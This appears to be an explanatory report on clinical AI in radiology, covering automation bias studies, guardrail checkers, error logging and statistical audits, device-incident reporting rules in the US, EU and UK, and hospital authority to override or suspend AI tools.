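In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS grades. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

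| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the table, even the most experienced readers were roughly half as accurate with wrong suggestions as with right ones. Part of that gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product.

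Later studies had similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiment, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

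Experience seems to partly protect clinicians from following wrong AI advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that distinguished right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. In the ear infection study *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students followed wrong advice most often.

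Clinicians also ignore correct AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for changes in the lining of the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Hiding wrong AI answers from clinicians like these might prevent few errors, and reliably showing them when the AI is right could help more.

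AI advice can still correct more diagnoses than it spoils. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. A guardrail would help if it stopped the advice that led doctors to abandon right diagnoses without also stopping much of the advice that led them to correct wrong ones.

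### When a "high confidence" label is wrong

Some errors pass every check, including errors where all of Stanford's checking networks agreed with the detector. If the platform labels these answers "high confidence", the radiologist may look less closely at the errors that only a person can still catch.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The detector in the first worked example makes 60 errors per 1,000 scans. Suppose a radiologist without a guardrail catches 80% of them, which leaves 12. With the guardrail, the checker flags 48 of the 60 errors and misses 12, and the radiologist catches 95% of the flagged errors.

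| Radiologist's catch rate for unflagged errors | Flagged errors that remain | Unflagged errors that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| 0% | 2.4 | 12.0 | 14.4 |

If the label reduces the radiologist's catch rate for unflagged errors from 80% to 20%, the guardrail prevents no errors overall. If the rate falls below 20%, more errors are missed than without the guardrail.

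Nobody knows how large the real reduction is. The ultrasound study suggests that high confidence lowers accuracy, but it has the problems described above. In the German screening programme, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms tagged normal as on those without a prediction. They may have been using their time sensibly, or they may have been less vigilant. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see the same wrong answers with or without the label.

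Until there is such a test, a hospital could label only the doubtful answers. Some radiologists might still take the absence of a label as reassurance, so training should cover the errors that checks miss. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which 175 university students classified invented tissue samples, and those warned that the AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. Practising clinicians may respond differently.

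### Alert fatigue

People who get many needless warnings tend to start ignoring all warnings. Medication alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, are a well-studied example. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

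Sorting alerts by severity can lead doctors to accept more of them. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared a hospital that did this with one that interrupted doctors in the same way for every drug interaction. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, although the first hospital's system blocked the most dangerous combinations.

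A high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue. In the first worked example, about two in three flags are false, so a radiologist with perfect judgment would override about two-thirds. If radiologists overrode 90 of every 100 flags, they would be ignoring at least 23 real errors. A hospital should compare its override rate with the share of flags that turn out to be false.

The same kind of sorting could work for guardrails. The platform might interrupt a radiologist only for a withheld positive, show other doubtful answers on the worklist without an alert, and send crashes to IT staff. In the example, this would cut interruptions from 142 to 50 per 1,000 scans.

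### Correcting a result after release

Sometimes a clinician discovers an error after the platform has released the result. Suppose an AI marks three nodules on a chest CT, and a radiologist later recognises one as a blood vessel. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) sets out how software should correct the archive.

1. It records the radiologist's verdict on each nodule in a separate status file.
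2. It creates a new result with the two remaining nodules.
3. It marks the old result "Rejected for Quality Reasons".
4. The archive hides the old result from ordinary view but keeps it available to quality-control software.

If the radiologist rejects all three nodules, the software creates no replacement. The next doctor may then see an empty space again, so the platform should add a notice that a radiologist rejected the result. The specification also has no severity levels, so a trivial mislabelling and a dangerous false finding get the same kind of rejection.

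Correcting the archive may not be enough, because report-writing software, clinical databases and decision-support tools can all use the original result, and someone has to find and correct those copies. The radiologist's report may also need an addendum. Under IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a report with an addendum has the status "amended", and the specification does not cover the status "corrected". A referring doctor might be unable to tell from the status alone whether the radiologist added a minor remark or reversed the diagnosis.

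If the error could affect treatment, the radiologist should phone the treating doctor before anyone cleans up the files. The same applies when an AI result arrives late and contradicts a signed report. For example, a haemorrhage alert that arrives an hour after the radiologist reported no bleed may help nobody if it goes into the archive without anyone being told.

What to tell patients depends on whether the failure affected their care. If a guardrail withholds an answer and a radiologist promptly reads the scan, the patient gets the same care as in a hospital without AI, and there may be nothing to disclose. If a wrong or withheld result changed or delayed treatment, the patient should hear what happened, what the correct finding is and what the doctors will do next, as with any other diagnostic error. Fan recommends explaining uncertainty to patients in terms they can understand, without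 alarming them unnecessarily. A confidence score with no explanation would probably confuse patients and cause needless alarm.

If a hospital finds that a model performs unfairly for one community, Cardoso and colleagues want the problem disclosed in detail to that community's patients and carers as well as its healthcare providers.

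## Recording failures and reporting them

A patient has a head CT after a fall. The haemorrhage detector reports no bleed, the checker releases that answer, and the radiologist, who sees it beside the scan, also reports no bleed. The patient goes home but returns three days later, confused, and a second scan shows a large collection of blood pressing on the brain. The radiologist who reads the second scan opens the first and finds a thin rim of blood just inside the skull.

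The hospital now has to work out why the detector, the checker and the first radiologist all missed the bleed. It also has to find out whether other patients are at risk, and tell the people who can fix the problem.

### What the log must contain

Staff can reconstruct the case only if the platform saved the details at the time. The entries below are invented, and the checker in them is a group of five networks like Stanford's.

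| Entry | This case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input identifier | Scan number and a digital fingerprint of the files | Did the detector analyse this scan, and all of it? |
| Detector version | 3.2.1 | Had the vendor changed the detector since the hospital tested it? |
| Checker version | 1.4 | Had anyone changed the checker? |
| Output | No bleed | What did the detector answer? |
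| Score | 4 of 5 networks reported a bleed | How close did the checker come to a flag? |
| Threshold | Withhold a negative only if all 5 report a bleed | Would another setting have caught the error? |
| Action | Released at 02:14 | Did the platform follow its own rule? |
| Notice | "No bleed detected", without a warning | What did the radiologist see? |
| Clinician's decision | Reported clear at 02:31, after opening the AI result | Could the AI have influenced the reading? |
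| Later diagnosis | Bleed, three days later | Was the answer wrong? |

A technical log of run times and crashes would contain few of these entries.

Here the score and the threshold show that the checker released the answer because it was one vote short of a flag. Staff can search the log for other released negatives with four votes and reread those scans first. If none of the networks had reported a bleed, no threshold would have helped, and the hospital would need a better checker. Staff could not tell these two situations apart from a log that recorded only "released".

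The later diagnosis is probably the hardest entry to fill in. It arrives days or weeks after the scan, often in a different computer system and sometimes at a different hospital, so someone has to link the two. Some bleeds inside the skull grow slowly and cause symptoms only after several weeks. A platform that deletes its logs after 30 days would by then have no entry to link the diagnosis to.

Language models need a more detailed version entry in the log. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, notes that a generative tool can change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategy, guardrails or user interface. A log that records only the product's name and version number could miss most of these changes.

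### Errors that nobody flagged

The hospital learned of this error because the patient came back. Flagged cases can't show how many other errors the hospital has missed. In the first worked example, the checker flagged 142 of 1,000 answers, and 48 of those 142 were wrong. A second hospital could have the same figures and a much worse checker if many more of its 858 unflagged answers were wrong.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
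|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 142 | 142 |
| Errors among them | 48 | 48 |
| Errors released without a flag | 12 | 120 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 29% |

Staff who review only flagged answers see only the cases in the first two rows. To find the cases in the other two, they also need to review a random sample of released answers, as with the notes that pass an LLM judge.

Suppose clinicians audit 300 released answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is

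(1 − p)^300

The chance of finding no errors in an audit of 300 cases falls to 5% when the true error rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099. A clean audit is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of cases audited gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Answers audited, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Reading time at five minutes each |
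|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

One error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. In this example, a hospital that takes 100 head CTs a day would release about 31,000 answers a year, so even a 1% error rate would mean about 310 wrong answers.

Positive and negative answers need separate audits. Among the released negatives in the example, only 4 in 688 (0.6%) are missed bleeds. Reviewers who audited 300 of these negatives would find fewer than two missed bleeds on average, and in about one audit in six they would find none.

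The hospital can use its radiologists' time better by sampling doubtful answers more heavily, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it has released 10,000 negatives, including 300 in which three or four networks reported a bleed. Radiologists reread all 300 and find 30 missed bleeds. They also reread a random 300 of the other 9,700 and find one. The estimate is 30 + 9,700 × 1/300, or about 62 missed bleeds. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, where the estimate rests on a single bleed and the true number could be as high as about 150.

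The auditors also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of errors and find none in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Later scans and diagnoses are better evidence than another reading of the same image, though most patients don't have a second scan.

### Who hears about the missed bleed

The hospital's safety team should get the report first, because it can preserve the log and start searching for similar cases. The detector's manufacturer should get it next, because only the manufacturer can tell whether other hospitals have reported the same kind of miss. The manufacturer may never learn the later diagnosis unless the hospital sends it. If another company supplies the checker or the platform, that company needs the report too. A hospital that built its own checker has to investigate that part itself.

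Whether a failure must be reported to a regulator depends on the law and on what happened to the patient. The main reporting deadlines under device law are as follows.

| | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
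| European Union | Depends on national law | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration and 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Great Britain | Reports through the Yellow Card scheme | The same 15, 10 and 2 days, under rules in force since June 2025 |

In the US, the missed bleed probably qualifies as a serious injury if the patient needed surgery to prevent lasting damage. The hospital has to report it if the detector may have contributed to the harm, even without proof that it did and even if the radiologist also made an error.

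Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, describes the British rules as part of a wider shift in 2026, when the UK, the EU and the US each moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but for medical devices, paragraph 10 limits this duty to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The missed bleed would therefore be reported under device law. An Article 73 report might also be necessary if the investigation found that the detector missed far more bleeds in one ethnic group, since that could amount to discrimination.

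A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the main duties for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

Article 73 seems to apply already, but medical device makers probably have nothing to report under it before August 2028. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, the rule that classes medical devices as high-risk is in the postponed part. This could still change, because AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,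 a Slovenian regulator's guide, describes a new mechanism for limiting the Act in certain sectors.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 contains two ideas that a hospital could adopt anyway. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that an organisation using an AI system should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. Nobody should alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until the authorities know. For the missed bleed, this means saving a working copy of the detector and checker before anyone installs an update or changes the threshold.

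### Why few wrong answers reach the regulator

If the first radiologist had noticed the bleed that the detector missed, the patient would have been treated promptly and not injured, so the hospital would have had no duty to report. The manufacturer's duty would have depended on whether the miss was a malfunction, which US rules define as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

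A detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one bleed in ten, so its manufacturer can reasonably treat any single miss as normal performance. In draft guidance that compares definitions across several laws, the European Commission (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and an expected miss may not count as one. The 20 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans in the worked example might therefore go unreported, as might the extra misses in the first months of a real decline. Only a count of many cases would show that sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%.

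Published analyses of US reports fit this explanation. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to result in harm. Staff can notice a poor image or a failed upload more easily than a confident wrong answer, which looks like any other answer. The 82% is therefore a share of the events people report, not a measure of how often the algorithms are wrong.

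*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports on roughly 950 devices and concluded that the existing system is inadequate for assessing their safety.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the report form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no place for details specific to AI. It suggested adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients. These fields would make reports more useful, but errors that nobody notices would still go unreported.

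Some manufacturers think the present rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their argument that quality-management rules already require them to monitor feedback, handle complaints and control faulty products. The rules do require this, but people only complain about errors they notice. Unless the manufacturer also collects audited results from hospitals, it has no information about the errors that nobody noticed.

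### The FDA's questions about generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. It is not draft or final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on 19 October.

The paper includes three ways to monitor a device after sale:

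- **Re-benchmarking.** The manufacturer repeats the tests the device passed before sale, on a schedule or after a change.
- **Sampled review.** Independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- **Drift monitoring.** The manufacturer looks for changes in performance over time.

Re-benchmarking is well suited to detecting a changed model, including a change made by its outside supplier. But the test has to be large. If a device scored 92% on 500 questions before sale and 90% on a fresh set of 500 afterwards, chance could easily explain the difference. Repeating the same 500 questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because staff can see which answers changed. Neither a fresh set nor a repeated one would detect a problem that affects only a particular hospital's patients, but sampled review could, within the limits of the audit calculation above.

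The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. According to Hall Render, it recognises that such agents would need evaluating too, which again raises the problem of validating LLM judges. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes a related passage on testing before sale: human experts who grade a device's answers should be independent of its maker, and this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

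The FDA is already funding research on this question. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports a contract to develop a panel of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations.

The most contentious idea, which the FDA raises as a question, is to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is right about the limits of premarket studies, though it also sells services to the companies that would save money. But monitoring finds an error only after patients have been exposed to it, and ruling out a 1% error rate could take hundreds of careful reviews.

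Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested before that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring ideas. Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA followed a similar 2019 paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

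The FDA also has not decided who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

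That argument is strong for re-benchmarking, which requires access to the device and its test cases. It is weaker for the missed bleed, because the hospital chose the five-vote threshold and holds the later diagnosis, so the developer could not have found the cause alone.

### ECRI's contract and reporting network

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, has an FDA contract to study how AI devices perform in hospitals. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the hospitals' names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

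*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and that ECRI will publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. The hospitals that volunteer may have better staff and records than most, which could make the devices look safer than they are elsewhere.

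ECRI has run a free, confidential reporting service for device problems since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the service to errors and near misses that involve AI (ECRI, 2026). Staff can report a wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient, so the service suits many of the cases that regulators never see. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues public warnings about serious hazards.

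ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, not error rates, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The uncertainty among the 35% may be due more to the state of hospital records than to AI.

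Voluntary reports, like flags, don't measure how often a tool fails. If ECRI receives 50 reports about one AI scribe and 5 about another, the first may be worse, or it may have ten times as many users. Reports can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but hospitals still need random audits to estimate how common it is.

### Who can overrule a tool or switch it off

In the Las Vegas talk, Schabacker urged hospitals to answer the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides that authority into three decisions: overriding a result, suspending the tool across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A hospital might assign them as follows.

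| Decision | Who could take it | Typical reason | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one result | The clinician treating the patient or reading the scan | The AI answer conflicts with the scan | Audit a sample of both accepted and rejected results |
| Suspend the tool | A named senior clinician on duty, at any hour | Results attached to the wrong patients, or an untested update | Run an unannounced drill at night |
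| Restore the tool | A small group including a clinician, IT staff and someone from the safety team | The cause is known and the repair has passed its tests | Review what happened in the weeks after each restart |

The power to override a result does little good if clinicians don't use it well. Schabacker gave the example of a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has read. A brief glance satisfies the rule, so the hospital can't tell from compliance how often reviewers catch serious errors. It has to measure how often they do, for instance by auditing results and counting how many wrong answers the original reviewer had accepted.

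Suspension needs to be quick. Suppose a faulty update makes the detector miss half of all bleeds at a trauma centre that scans 20 patients with a bleed each day. If the night staff have to wait 12 hours for a manager, the detector will miss about five more bleeds. A drill can measure how long the tool's results keep appearing after the first report, and check whether every radiologist received the notice. An incident review can then compare that time with the time taken in a real failure.

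Suspending a useful tool also does harm, because positive results no longer move urgent scans up the queue. One missed bleed is therefore a poor reason to switch off a detector that normally misses one in ten. The hospital should set its criteria in advance and calculate how often they would trigger a suspension. Suppose it audits 300 released negatives a month and suspends the detector if five or more are missed bleeds. At the normal rate of 0.6%, chance alone would cause a suspension after about 3% of audits. If the rate tripled, each audit would have only about a 60% chance of triggering one. A lower limit for an urgent investigation, such as three missed bleeds, would give earlier warning without stopping the tool.

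Before restoring a tool, the hospital can run it on live cases without letting its answers affect care, which the FDA's discussion paper calls "shadow deployment". Staff decide beforehand what result would be good enough, then compare the tool's answers with the radiologists' reports.

Nothing in the log for the missed bleed justifies suspending the detector. The simplest repair is to lower the checker's threshold from five votes to four. Staff can first apply the new rule to the saved scores from the past few months to see how many more scans radiologists would have to review each day. The audit would help staff estimate how many of those extra scans contain a bleed.
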